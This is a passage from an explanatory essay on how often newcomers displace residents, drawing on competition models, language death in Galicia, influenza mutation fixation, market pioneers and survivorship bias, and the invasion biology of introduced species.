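With β at 1.1, the share follows a logistic curve with an *s* of exactly 0.1. With β at 0.9, a researcher who fitted a logistic curve to the first 20 generations would get an *s* of about 0.095 and forecast a share of 95% by generation 80, about double the true figure. These equations contain no randomness, so this error is separate from the fictitious selection that comes from keeping only the winners.

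Early success shows only that α is small enough for the newcomer to spread. To learn β, we have to observe how a few residents fare where the newcomer already dominates. Ecologists can sometimes arrange this in a tank or a field plot. For technologies and peoples, the nearest substitute is to check whether the resident is still declining in places or uses where the newcomer arrived long ago.

The Lotka-Volterra model still leaves no room for a reversal. With fixed coefficients, a newcomer that begins to spread among settled residents keeps increasing until it reaches its final level, and the residents keep decreasing. A newcomer can advance and then retreat only by chance or if the coefficients change, as they did when Americans changed their minds about margarine. Dattee and colleagues describe another such change, which innovation researchers call the sailing ship effect, in which a threatened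 technology improves in response to its challenger and delays its own replacement. Robinson, in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change*, objects more broadly to models built on competition, arguing that technologies probably help each other's development about as much as they hinder it. In the equations, a newcomer that helps the resident has a negative β, and the resident then recovers from rarity whatever the carrying capacities are.

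### Language death and the case of Galicia

The same argument has already played out among researchers who model competing languages. Abrams and Strogatz (2003) fitted a simple model to the decline of Welsh, Scottish Gaelic, Quechua and other endangered languages. In their model everyone speaks one of two languages, and people switch towards the language with more speakers and higher status. If *x* is the share speaking the first language and σ is its status, from 0 to 1, then

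$$\frac{dx}{dt}=c\left[(1-x)\,\sigma x^a-x\,(1-\sigma)(1-x)^a\right]$$

The first term represents people taking up the language, and the second represents people dropping it. The constant *c* sets how fast people switch, and the exponent *a* sets how strongly a language's size affects the rate at which people switch to it.

The exponent *a* also determines whether both languages survive: they do when it is below 1, but when it is above 1, the mixed state is unstable and one language dies. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017), a review, reports that the fits consistently gave an exponent above 1, about 1.31. With that exponent, a language with a status of 0.4 dies out unless more than 79% of people speak it. With an exponent of 0.8, the same language would settle at about 12% of the population.

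Unlike the logistic curve, the equation allows coexistence for some values of its exponent. The exponent fitted to the data rules coexistence out, but the data came from languages in decline, and such a sample will tend to give an exponent under which languages die.

A model without bilingual people cannot describe Galicia, in northwest Spain, where most people spoke both Galician and Castilian Spanish and minorities spoke only one. In *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, Mira and Paredes (2005) also noticed that the language pairs in the earlier sample (Welsh and English, Scottish Gaelic and English, and Quechua and Spanish) are all so different that people who speak only one language cannot converse with people who speak only the other. Galician and Castilian both come from Latin, and their speakers can partly understand one another.

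Mira and Paredes therefore added a bilingual group and a similarity parameter *k*, the fraction of people taking up a second language who keep their first. When *k* is 0 and nobody is bilingual, their equations reduce to those of Abrams and Strogatz. In numerical trials they found, for each level of status, a minimum *k* above which a bilingual group persists and both languages survive. Below that minimum, the lower-status language dies out.

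Mira and Paredes's fit to Galicia gave an exponent of 1.50, a status of 0.26 for Galician and a *k* of 0.80. With that exponent and status, their equations require a *k* of at least about 0.86 for the two languages to coexist permanently. The fitted curve therefore shows a long period with many bilinguals but ends with Castilian alone. Galicia shows that the older model lacked something essential, but the fit is weaker evidence that the two languages would have coexisted permanently. Conditions also changed when political support began to raise the status of Galician in 1978, the year Mira and Paredes ended their data.

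Adding bilingual speakers to a model doesn't guarantee coexistence. *A spectrum of complexity uncovers Dunbar's number and other leaps* (2022) notes that some bilingual models have no stable state with both languages, and uses one that allows either coexistence or the loss of a language, so that data can be used to determine which occurs. *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (2021) criticises two older models, one with bilinguals and one without, because they produce coexistence only when *a* is below 1, which implies that people are only loosely attached to their languages. Its own model includes people's preference for a language and how easily they can learn the other one.

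### Thresholds that stop a front

Models of invasion across a landscape can also produce a stall. Some populations shrink when they are too sparse, for instance because individuals cannot find mates, and ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Suppose an animal lives in separate patches of woodland and needs at least 20 individuals in a patch to increase. If only 15 cross from the last occupied patch to the next, the new colony dies out, and so does every later colony of that size. The front stays where it is, even though the animal is thriving behind it. Sarels (2012), in *Generalized traveling wave in heterogeneous media*, proved that an Allee effect can pin a front this way when the environment is uneven. According to *Pinned, locked, pushed, and pulled traveling waves in structured environments* (2018), pinning requires a fragmented habitat, a strong Allee effect and a dispersal rate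 below a critical value. In *Invasions in heterogeneous habitats in the presence of advection* (2012), bad ground wider than a critical width halted the invasion however large the good areas were, whereas under logistic growth the invasion kept moving. A forecaster who assumes logistic growth would therefore miss this kind of stall.

### When the simple curve is right

The logistic curve is still a sound model for the replacements it fits. In the worked example, it was exact when β was 1.1, and allowing for coexistence would only have added a parameter that the researcher would have estimated badly. Coronavirus variants that compete for the same hosts can come close to that case, as the good fit for Omicron suggests. Peterka argues that a model should have as few parameters as possible, and the logistic curve has two.

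Marchetti and colleagues also tested their version by estimating its parameters from world energy data for 1900 to 1920 alone and comparing the resulting curves with the next 50 years. The curves matched the data closely, with an error of about 7% at the end, despite a depression and a world war. The close fit led them to write that the energy system seemed to have "a schedule, a will, and a clock". However, the fuels in the test were wood, coal, oil and natural gas, all of which had become major sources by the time anyone ran it. The curve that strayed was for natural gas, which had only 2% of the market in 1920.

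In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) defends S-curves as summaries and benchmarks, but warns that careless use turns contested processes into "stories of inevitability". Overconfident fits are especially likely for technologies in their formative phase. One safeguard is to fit a model that permits both endings and report every ending the data allow. A forecaster at generation 20 of the worked example would then give two figures for generation 80, 97% and 46%.

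## How often does a newcomer that is rising go on to take over?

The forecaster at generation 20 had two figures, 97% and 46%, because both models fitted the early rise. One way to choose between them is to count how many of the earlier newcomers that reached the same share went on to take over. This works only if someone recorded the newcomers before anyone knew which would win. Few historical records meet that condition, but those for seasonal influenza do, because laboratories around the world have sequenced it continuously for decades.

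### Influenza mutations caught at 30%

*Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues, 2021) studied A/H3N2, the fastest-evolving type of seasonal influenza. It used 44,976 sequences of the haemagglutinin (HA) gene and 36,300 of the neuraminidase (NA) gene, all from 2000 onwards. These genes encode the virus's two main surface proteins, which human antibodies attack. A mutation that changes one of these proteins can help the virus infect people who are immune to older strains, so biologists expect many new mutations in these genes to spread because they benefit the virus.

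The researchers sorted the sequences by month and tracked the share of each amino acid at each position in the two proteins. A trajectory starts when a previously absent amino acid passes 5%, so a mutation enters the record regardless of what happens to it later. The trajectory ends when the share stays below 5% (the mutation is lost) or above 95% (it has fixed) for two months in a row.

The researchers then picked out the 120 mutations that had risen from nothing and were seen at a share of about 30%. If selection had been driving most of these mutations upwards, their average share should have kept rising, but it stayed flat. The average had risen before that point only because the researchers had picked mutations that had risen. Two months later, the shares were scattered roughly evenly above and below 30%, and after a year a mutation that had neither died out nor taken over could be at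 almost any share.

The average counts a fixed mutation as 100% and a lost one as 0%, so if the average stays at 30%, about three in ten of the mutations eventually fix. At other starting points, the chance of fixing was also close to the mutation's current share, which is what the fixation formula gives for a variant with no advantage. Of the mutations seen above 25%, 40% were gone within a year. By comparison, in the model population of 1,000 described earlier, a variant with a steady 1% advantage that has reached 20% fixes 98% of the time.

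(The 120 trajectories are fewer than 120 separate contests, because mutations carried by the same viruses rise and fall together. Grouping such mutations did not significantly change the results.)

Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues also looked for ways to tell in advance which mutations would fix. The obvious candidates were mutations at epitopes, the places where antibodies bind. Of four published lists of epitope sites, only the shortest, with seven sites, picked out mutations that fixed more often than their share would suggest. Even that result may come from selecting on the outcome, since earlier researchers had identified many of the listed sites after seeing which ones changed quickly. The local branching index was almost no help, although forecasters had used it as a sign of fitness. It measures how densely the virus's family tree branches around a strain. Mutations that had arisen more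 than once fixed somewhat more often than others, as did those found in many regions.

The method does not automatically produce a flat average. In A/H1N1pdm, the influenza virus that caused the 2009 pandemic, the 89 mutations caught near 30% kept rising slightly on average, and new amino acids fixed at a rate moderately but consistently above their current share.

Simulated viruses were even more predictable. Periodic changes in the environment altered which mutations were favoured, and a full sweep took about 400 generations. When the environment changed every 1,000 generations, nearly every mutation that rose above a few percent went on to fix. When it changed every ten generations, or about 40 times per sweep, the odds fell to roughly those of A/H1N1pdm. Even when favoured mutations competed very strongly, a rising mutation's chance of fixing was higher than its current share of the population,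 so such competition alone probably does not explain the A/H3N2 results.

### Counting from the first appearance

Selection does affect these mutations. Meijers, Ruchnewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution*, counted every mutation they could find in the A/H3N2 HA gene between 1968 and 2020, including those that never became common. The table compares changes at the three epitopes on the head of the protein with silent mutations, which don't change the protein. The percentages are calculated from their counts.

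| | Arose | Reached 5% | Took over | Took over, as a share of all that arose | Took over, as a share of those that reached 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes at the head epitopes | 6,160 | 483 | 120 | 1.9% | 25% |
| Silent mutations | 29,216 | 1,280 | 186 | 0.6% | 15% |

Mutations at the epitopes were three times as likely to take over as silent mutations, counted from their first appearance. Most of this difference arises while the mutations are still below about 30% frequency. Meijers and colleagues found that the signal of selection flattens out above that level, which agrees with the flat average in the 2021 study.

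The 25% looks much too high if a mutation's chance of taking over is close to its current share, and silent mutations that reached 5% also took over far more than 5% of the time. One likely reason is that sequences were scarce in the early decades, so many mutations were already well past 5% when they first appeared in the data. Comparing the two rows is therefore safer than relying on either percentage alone.

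As with the invented contacts earlier, the success rate depends on which cases are counted. The 120 successes are 2% of the total if the count includes the 5,677 mutations that never reached 5%, and 25% if it leaves them out.

### Advantages that expire

How can selection favour a mutation strongly at 5% and hardly at all at 30%? Barrat-Charlaix and Neher (2024), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of adapting pathogens and host immunity*, propose that the advantage wears off as the mutation spreads. At first the mutated virus can infect people who are immune to the older strains. Those people then become immune to it as well, and it loses its edge. In the simplest version of their model, *x* is the newcomer's share, *s* is its advantage, and ν sets how fast the advantage wears off:

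$$\frac{dx}{dt}=s\,x(1-x)\qquad\frac{ds}{dt}=-\nu\,x\,s$$

The first equation is the ordinary logistic curve. The second makes the advantage shrink faster the more common the newcomer becomes. If the advantage starts at *s*<sub>0</sub>, the share levels off at

$$F=1-e^{-s_0/\nu}$$

When ν is a third of *s*<sub>0</sub>, the newcomer reaches 95%. When the two are equal, it reaches 63%, and when ν is three times *s*<sub>0</sub>, it reaches 28%. While the newcomer is rare, all three cases look like the start of an ordinary sweep.

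The fate of a stalled mutation depends on later mutations. Suppose a mutation has stalled at 30%, and a new favoured variant arises that will spread to half of the virus population. The variant has a 30% chance of arising in a virus that carries the old mutation, which then rises to 65%, and a 70% chance of arising in one that doesn't, in which case the old mutation falls to 15%. The old mutation's expected frequency is therefore still 30%. If this keeps happening, the old mutation eventually fixes with a probability of 30%, even though selection caused every change in its frequency.

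Barrat-Charlaix and Neher built the model to explain the influenza data, so its fit to those data is only modest evidence for it. But the model also predicts when sweeps should finish. If nearly everyone has similar immunity, a mutation that escapes it has an advantage almost everywhere and can take over before that advantage wears off. Immunity is more likely to be this similar when a virus has only recently begun to infect humans, which would explain why A/H1N1pdm was more predictable than A/H3N2.

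The pandemic coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2, was newer still. Barrat-Charlaix and Neher repeated the earlier test on influenza data up to 2023 and on North American coronavirus sequences from 2020 to 2023, this time catching mutations at 40%. The influenza mutations again hovered around the share at which they had been caught, while the coronavirus mutations kept climbing steadily. (The two viruses differ greatly in how heavily they were sampled and how fast they adapt, so only the broad pattern is comparable.)

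Over longer periods the average for the coronavirus mutations fell again, because newer variants kept replacing older ones, as when Delta replaced Alpha and Omicron then replaced Delta. A rising mutation was therefore likely to keep rising in the short term but unlikely to last.

### Influenza forecasts since 2021

Several groups have since reported better influenza forecasts, but most were trying to choose a good vaccine strain rather than predict which mutations would take over. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive evolutionary modelling for influenza virus by site-based dynamics of mutations*, present beth-1, a method that estimates how fast each mutation is spreading and updates the estimate every season. Over 17 past seasons, the A/H3N2 strains chosen with beth-1 differed from the viruses that later circulated by an average of 7.5 amino acids in HA, compared with 9.5 for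 strains chosen by the local branching index and 11.7 for the World Health Organization's vaccine strains. Lou and colleagues also sent predictions for three seasons to the WHO in advance, and at the epitopes these matched the later viruses at least as well as the official strains did. *Influenza vaccine strain selection with an AI-based evolutionary and antigenicity model* (2025) reports a similar improvement over official choices in a test on ten past years.

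These gains are useful, but a strain can resemble next year's viruses even if nobody predicted which mutations would take over. Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues showed this with an artificial sequence made of the most common amino acid at each position. The sequence contains no information about which viruses are growing, yet it was slightly closer to future viruses than the strain with the highest local branching index.

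A more direct test is to forecast the future share of each clade, a group of viruses descended from one ancestor. *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* (Huddleston and Bedford, 2025) reports such forecasts for A/H3N2, allowing for the usual delay of about three months before sequences become public. For clades that already had at least 10% of the population, the 12-month forecasts missed by 20 percentage points on average, and the worst were 78 points too high or too low. The average miss was 15 points at six months and 10 at three months. The forecasts were not biased overall towards growth or decline. Among clades below 10%, however, growth was harder to predict than decline, and the model sometimes badly underestimated the clades that grew rapidly.

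Measuring immunity directly may help. In *High-throughput neutralization measurements correlate strongly with evolutionary success of human influenza strains*, Kikawa, Loes and colleagues (2026) tested blood from 95 children and adults against the A/H3N2 strains of 2023. The more people had weak antibodies against a strain, the faster it had grown that year. But the blood was collected in the second half of 2023, when that growth was largely over, so the result is not a forecast. A simple count of each strain's mutations also tracked growth well, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations with their data. Only 12 of the 62 strains had enough sequences for a reliable growth rate, and such strains tend to be the more successful ones. When the researchers included rarer strains, the link became somewhat weaker, though the growth rates were also noisier.

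None of this overturns the 2021 result. Forecasters can do better than chance over a few months, but Meijers and colleagues estimate that current methods can forecast at most about a year ahead, because new variants keep appearing.

### Flies, worms and bacteria in the laboratory

In evolution experiments, biologists keep a population under controlled conditions for many generations and sequence it along the way, so the record includes variants that stall. In fruit flies, rising variants often do. *Adaptation of Drosophila to a novel laboratory environment reveals temporally heterogeneous trajectories* describes a strong genetic response within 15 generations. The variants that changed fastest at first then appeared to level off, and most of the favoured variants had not fixed, meaning they had not completely replaced the alternatives. The paper cites an earlier long-term experiment that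 also failed to find fixation. The researchers who ran it suggested that as a trait gets close to its best value, further change brings less benefit, so selection on the variants behind it weakens.

Some of that slowdown may be the winner's curse again, if the researchers chose variants for their fast early change. But the winner's curse would not prevent those variants from eventually reaching fixation.

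*Genome-wide analysis of long-term evolutionary domestication in Drosophila melanogaster* (Phillips, Long and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar result from a much longer experiment. Over nearly 1,000 generations of flies, it found selection acting on variants that were present from the start, but no clear evidence of a new mutation arising and spreading to the whole population. Variants do not always stall in flies, though. *Rapid genomic changes in Drosophila melanogaster adapting to desiccation stress* (Kang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2016) found that many variants had fixed in flies bred to survive drying out, often the same ones in separate populations.

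*Parallel Genome-Wide Fixation of Ancestral Alleles in Partially Outcrossing Experimental Populations* (Chandler, 2014) reports that new mutations found in microbe experiments have usually spread to the whole population, whereas animal populations tend to show smaller shifts in how common their existing variants are. Chandler suggests that this is because the animals interbreed and start with more genetic variety. His own roundworms, which carried two harmful mutations and could either interbreed or fertilise themselves, showed apparent sweeps within 50 generations.

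A trait can also take over without any single variant doing so. In *Simple Phenotypic Sweeps Hide Complex Genetic Changes in Populations*, Maharjan, Liu and colleagues (2015) grew the bacterium *E. coli* for 60 days on limited sugar. The population's traits changed as smoothly as in a textbook sweep, but different combinations of between 7 and 26 common variants of several genes produced the change. An observer who tracked only the trait would have recorded a completed turnover and missed that many newcomers coexisted.

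### Market pioneers with and without the failures

The influenza and laboratory studies avoid the bias by including failures from the start. Measuring the same quantity with and without the failures would show how large the bias is. Business researchers have come close to doing this with market pioneers, the first firms to sell a new kind of product. Pioneers start in an empty market, so what happens to them is little evidence of how often newcomers displace residents, but researchers can still measure the effect of leaving out failures.

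By the early 1990s, many studies had found that pioneers kept a large market share for a long time. Two of the main databases behind this finding included only businesses that had survived. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) searched old periodicals and books for the first seller in each category, whether or not it had lasted. They looked for sources written at the time because memories change. In the 1960s, for example, a financial magazine called Howard Johnson's the "pioneer in restaurant franchising". Of the pioneers in 36 categories, 17 (47%) had failed, meaning they no longer sold the product under the original brand.

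| | Average market share | Still the market leader |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneers in survivor-only databases | About 30% | Almost half |
| Golder and Tellis's pioneers, survivors only | 19% | 21% |
| Golder and Tellis's pioneers, failures included | 10% | 11% |

(The 21% is calculated from their counts: four leaders among 19 survivors.)

The bottom two rows come from the same sample and differ only in that one leaves out the failures, which nearly doubles both figures. Golder and Tellis suggest that differences in definition and measurement may account for the other 11 points of market share. One of the databases let firms describe themselves as "one of the pioneers", and 52% did.

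Those differences are also partly selection on the outcome. Once the real pioneer has failed and been forgotten, a successful later firm can easily be mistaken for it. One earlier study treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier. Golder and Tellis tested this by looking at early leaders, the firms with the largest share when a market first began growing quickly. These firms entered 13 years after the pioneers on average, and their mean market share was 28%, almost exactly what the databases reported for "pioneers".

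The sample isn't random, and seven of its 36 categories were chosen because they had a famous pioneer. In those seven, the true pioneers averaged a 21% market share, against 6% in the 17 categories of recent consumer goods. The sample also leaves out products that nobody buys any more, along with the firms that pioneered them, because every category has a current market leader. The real failure rate could be higher than 47% as a result. Market boundaries are also debatable. Xerox was a latecomer to office copying, but a narrower definition of the market could make it a pioneer.

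Golder and Tellis also cite a study of Iowa newspapers between 1836 and 1976 that shows the same bias. The first newspaper outlived the second in towns where the market succeeded, but the two lasted equally long when failed markets were included. The novelty of the product may matter too. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a dissertation on industrial goods, found that pioneers outlived early followers when the product improved on an existing one, but not when it was really new.

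As with influenza, the odds depend on when you start counting. Golder and Tellis found that nearly half of the pioneers failed, compared with only 8% of the early leaders, and that more than half of the early leaders were still in first place at the time of the study.

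## How often do introduced species displace native ones?

Ecologists have far more contact events to count than business historians do. An introduced species is one that people have carried, deliberately or by accident, into a region where it did not live before. Tens of thousands of species now live in regions where people introduced them.

A species must pass through several stages to spread in a new place. First, people transport it there. Then it escapes or someone releases it, and from that point ecologists call it introduced. It becomes established once it has at least one self-sustaining population, and it may then spread far from where it started. Losses can be heavy even before release. Of 150 larks shipped to Australia in July 1860, only seven survived.

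An introduced species can do harm at any stage, and a parasite may do so as soon as it arrives. Some researchers therefore call a species "invasive" if it spreads widely, and others if it does harm. Neither use implies that a native species has disappeared.

### The tens rule

The best-known estimate of these odds is the tens rule, which the ecologist Mark Williamson developed in the 1980s and 1990s. It holds that about one species in ten gets through each stage of invasion. If people transport 10,000 species, about 1,000 will get loose, 100 will establish themselves and ten will become invasive. Those ten are 10% of the species that established themselves, 1% of those that got loose and 0.1% of those transported.

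Jeschke and Pyšek write in *Tens rule*, a chapter of *Invasion Biology* (Jeschke and Heger, eds., 2018), that the rule's 10% figure was not based on a model or developed argument. It expressed the idea that most introduced species fail or have little effect. Williamson himself allowed a range of 5% to 20%. When Jeschke and two colleagues surveyed more than 350 experts, the rule was still the seventh best known of 33 hypotheses. Jeschke and Pyšek call it a sort of "zombie idea".

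Their own count pooled 102 tests of the rule from 65 publications. On average, more than 40% of introduced species established and more than 30% of established species spread. (Too few studies covered the step from transport to release to give a clear figure.) The results differed between groups:

| | Get through a given stage | Do significant harm, out of those established | Do significant harm, out of those introduced |
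|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 24% | 18% | 6% |
| Invertebrates | 23% | over 30% | 15% |
| Vertebrates | 51% | over 30% | too few tests |

The figures in the first column are the most reliable. The figures for harm come from three to eight tests per group, and the underlying studies define harm differently. Jeschke and Pyšek suggest replacing the tens rule with a 50% rule for vertebrates and a 25% rule for everything else, but they acknowledge that these rules have no theoretical basis either.

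Mammals do best of all. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, reports that 79% of introduced mammals and 50% of introduced birds established, and that 63% and 34% of those became invasive. Multiplying the averages shows how far this is from the rule:

| Out of 1,000 introduced species | Establish | Become invasive |
|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 100 | 10 |
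| Birds | 500 | 170 |
| Mammals | 790 | about 500 |

Aquatic species also establish more often than the rule predicts. García-Berthou, Alcaraz and colleagues (2005) found that, on average, 63% of the aquatic species introduced into six European countries had become established.

The revision is smaller for land plants. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) used a database of 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive ones. It found that 17% to 25% of established plants become invasive worldwide, according to *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary by NE CASC, a US climate research centre. The rate ranged from 7.2% on some continental mainlands to 33% on tropical islands. It averaged 11.1% in the northeastern United States and neighbouring Canada, close to the 10% that the tens rule predicts. The summary traces that rule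 to small samples from Great Britain and Australia.

### One species, many attempts

These percentages count species, and a species may have been released many times. If each release independently has a 10% chance of founding a lasting population, a species released seven times has a 52% chance of establishing somewhere. The 50% figure for birds is therefore compatible with nine out of ten releases failing.

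The rate depends on the period and the area studied. Jeschke and Pyšek point out that a team repeating a 1990s study today, with the same species in the same region, would normally find a higher rate because more releases have happened since. A species is also more likely to find somewhere suitable in the whole United States than in Liechtenstein. A figure that pools decades of arrivals across a continent therefore doesn't give a forecaster the odds for a single arrival.

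The number of individuals released also matters, for the same reason that a gene variant with ten copies is more likely to survive than one with a single copy. Several often-repeated stories about birds that established from a handful of founders are poorly supported, because the original sources frequently don't give the number released or because other birds of the same species had been released nearby.

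### Failures that nobody wrote down

All these counts need lists of failed introductions, which are poor. Zenni and Nuñez (2012), in *The elephant in the room*, found that researchers often report failed invasions as anecdotes or ignore them. Yet most introductions are not expected to lead to an invasion, and a species that is invasive in one area is frequently harmless in another. Zenni and Nuñez argue that failures give basic information about what decides the outcome, because a study of successes alone cannot compare them with failures.

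Missing records of failed introductions led researchers to overestimate how many introduced bird species establish themselves in Hawaii and Britain. Researchers also overestimated the share that become invasive, because invasive species were reported more often than harmless ones.

Suppose a record lists 100 introduced species, of which 50 established. If it captured only half of the failures, the true establishment rate is 50 in 150, or 33%. For the rate to be 10%, as the tens rule predicts, the record would have to have missed 400 of 450 failures, or about 89%. A gap that large is conceivable for insects that arrive unnoticed in cargo, but harder to believe for mammals and birds, which have the best records of failure and also the highest success rates. If missing failures fully explained the high published rates, the best-recorded groups should have the lowest rates. The true rates are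 probably below the published ones, but for vertebrates they are probably still well above 10%.

Researchers also study explanations for success more than explanations for failure. An introduced species may thrive because it has left its natural enemies behind ("enemy release"), or struggle because it has lost the pollinators and other partners it depends on (the "missed mutualist hypothesis"). In 2022 the literature index Web of Science held 1,084 papers containing the first phrase and three containing the second.

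However, harm may be undercounted. Critics who scored the introductory sections of 300 papers recently accused the whole field of bias against non-native species. Simberloff and colleagues (2024) reply that ecologists at first believed very few introduced species were a problem, and changed their minds as the research accumulated. They add that most introduced species have still had too little study. Leaving out failed introductions makes newcomers look stronger than they are, but leaving successful ones unstudied can hide the harm they do. Nobody knows the size of either error well enough to work out the net bias.

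### Booms that did not last

An introduced species can also decline after it becomes established. Canadian waterweed clogged British canals and rivers in the nineteenth century and later declined. Other introduced populations have crashed long after they seemed secure, for reasons nobody could identify. An ecologist who assessed these species at their peak would have counted each as a success.

It is hard to know how common busts are, because the usual measure exaggerates them. Ecologists often compare the highest recorded count with the lowest count that follows. Suppose a population is steady at about 100, but good years, bad years and counting errors make the yearly counts vary between 50 and 200. If the 200 comes before the 50, the population appears to have crashed by 75%. Tests on simulated data confirm that the measure severely overestimates both how often busts happen and how deep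 they are. Picking the peak year is another form of selecting on the outcome, and here it makes the introduced species look weaker than it was.

Native populations also boom and bust when conditions change quickly, so some real booms and busts have nothing to do with invasion. A rise and fall in numbers is therefore not enough to tell what caused the fall or whether an introduced species will recover.

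### From invasion to extinction

Everything so far concerns whether the newcomer thrives. Whether a native species disappears is a separate matter, and it happens far less often. IPBES's *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts*, a factsheet from the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, gives global totals:

| | Number of species | Share of those established |
|---|---|---|
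| Established outside their native range | over 37,000 | 100% |
| Documented harmful impacts | over 3,500 | about 9% |
| Documented as causing local extinctions of native species | at least 218 | about 0.6% |

The 9% is close to the tens rule, but it is a minimum because it counts only documented harm. In the studies that Jeschke and Pyšek pooled, the share was about one in four. The 0.6% is a minimum for the same reason. Together, the 218 species caused 1,215 documented local extinctions, in which a native species disappeared from one place but may survive elsewhere.

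The same factsheet also reports that invasive species contributed, alone or with other causes, to 60% of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants. This is compatible with present records linking fewer than 1% of established introduced species to an extinction, because the 60% is calculated only from species that went extinct, which selects on the outcome. It is the right figure for explaining past extinctions, but a badly misleading one for predicting what the next newcomer will do.

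Other sources give lower shares even for the first question. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* lists invasive species among the causes of extinction for 261 of 782 extinct animals (33%) and 39 of 153 extinct plants (25%). They are still the most frequent cause, ahead of hunting, harvesting and agriculture. *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species* puts their contribution at about 16% of documented extinctions. The sources use different lists of extinct species, and they may also use different rules for assigning a cause when several contributed.

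### Eaten or outcompeted

Most of these extinctions do not fit a replacement model. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to wipe out a native species. When cats eat the last birds of a ground-nesting species, the cats do not take up the birds' way of life, so the competition equations do not describe what happened. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* examined twelve groups of invasive mammals on islands and found that four of them (rats, cats, pigs, and the weasel and mongoose families) accounted for most of the variation in local losses of threatened vertebrates. Disease can do similar damage. One invasive lineage of chytrid fungus threatens many amphibian species around the world.

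Introduced species do the most harm on islands, where native species are more vulnerable. *A review of predator exclusion fencing to create mainland islands in Hawaiʻi* attributes 86% of extinctions on oceanic islands to invasive species. Many island animals evolved without mammalian predators, so they lack defences against them, and they have nowhere else to go. Islands are not always easier to invade, however. Jeschke found no significant link between the size of an island or continent and the success of mammals and birds introduced there.

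Plants show the effects of competition most clearly, because they don't hunt each other. In New Zealand, 2,069 introduced plant species have spread into the wild on their own, and they outnumber the native plant species. Three native plant extinctions have been documented there, according to a newspaper report on work by the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines (Zimmer 2008). *Species Invasions and Extinction*, by Sax and Gaines, reports an almost perfect one-to-one match between the numbers of introduced and native plant species across oceanic islands. Since competition has eliminated few of the natives, a typical island now has about twice as many plant species as it used to. Nearly all of these introductions count as contact events that have so far ended in coexistence.

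Introduced species have clearly replaced native ones in some places. On Mauritius, *Ecological Effects of the Invasive Giant Madagascar Day Gecko* found that the island's own day geckos had dwindled or vanished wherever the larger Madagascan species lived. Local residents thought this had taken less than 12 years. The larger gecko competes with the natives by driving them away from flowers and tree sap, but it may also eat them, so even in this case it is unclear whether competition caused the replacement.

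Rats in New Zealand are harder to score. *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* reports that the Pacific rat was the country's only rodent for 600 years. It disappeared from most of the North Island between 1850 and 1860 and from most of the South Island in the 1890s, while house mice and Norway rats from European ships were spreading. Early observers blamed the Norway rat, but recent modelling points more strongly to the ship rat, another European arrival. Yet all three rats live together on Stewart Island, where there are no mice or stoats, and elsewhere around the Pacific. Because the same two species can coexist on one island after one has replaced the other elsewhere, a list with one row per pair of species would get one of these outcomes wrong.

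People are responsible for most reversals of invasions on islands. Conservationists have removed invasive mammals from a growing number of islands, which has prevented several extinctions and allowed some native species to recover dramatically. These cases show that an established introduced species can be displaced, but they are poor evidence of how often native species recover without help.

### Unfinished replacement

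A serious objection to counting New Zealand's plants as coexistence is that a species can be doomed long before its last member dies. Ecologists call such species an extinction debt, and in long-lived plants the debt could persist for centuries. Sax and Gaines raise this possibility themselves and list the delay before extinction among the gaps in research.

*Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* describes how the debt could arise. Where habitat is split into patches, a weak competitor can survive alongside a strong one if it colonizes empty patches faster. People may upset this balance by bringing in a species without its natural enemies and repeatedly introducing more individuals. In the models, the relative numbers of the introduced species and similar native species shift gradually, and the native species can eventually go locally extinct.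 Extinction is most likely when the environment is also changing in other ways.

A simple model of this kind, with invented numbers, shows why the delay is such a problem for anyone keeping score. Let *n* be the share of patches held by the newcomer and *r* the share held by the resident. The newcomer takes over any patch it reaches, while the resident can settle only empty ones:

$$\frac{dn}{dt}=c_n\,n(1-n)-m\,n\qquad\frac{dr}{dt}=c_r\,r(1-n-r)-m\,r-c_n\,n\,r$$

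Each *c* is the rate at which a species colonises patches, and *m* is the rate at which the occupants of a patch die out by chance. Set *m* at 0.02 per year and *c<sub>n</sub>* at 0.04. The newcomer then settles at half the patches. The resident survives in the long run only if its own colonisation rate, *c<sub>r</sub>*, is above *c<sub>n</sub>*²/*m*, which is 0.08. Now compare a resident just below that threshold with one just above it, starting when each holds the other half of the patches:

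| Years | Resident's share if *c<sub>r</sub>* = 0.078 | Resident's share if *c<sub>r</sub>* = 0.082 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| 200 | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| 500 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| In the end | 0% | 1.2% |

After two centuries, the resident species that will eventually die out and the one that will survive differ by one percentage point. Few field surveys could detect that difference, and a list of extinctions would include neither species.

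With these numbers, both residents are very close to the threshold, so the delay is unusually long. A resident with a *c<sub>r</sub>* of 0.06 would occupy about 1.9% of patches after 200 years and less than 0.1% after 500. The lag argument therefore works best for natives that are only slightly outmatched, and it doesn't show that every present coexistence will end in replacement. According to the paper on life history tradeoffs, competing species have also coexisted for millions of years after past natural migrations. This is evidence for lasting coexistence, although the pairs we can observe today are the ones in which both species survived.

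The dispute is still open because the two sides disagree mainly about what will happen over the next few centuries. New Zealand's count of three extinctions does not capture declines in abundance, since a native plant that once covered half the landscape and now covers a twentieth of it is not extinct. Repeated surveys of abundance would be more informative, particularly where the introduced species has dominated longest.

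## What does the spread of modern humans look like when failed dispersals are counted?

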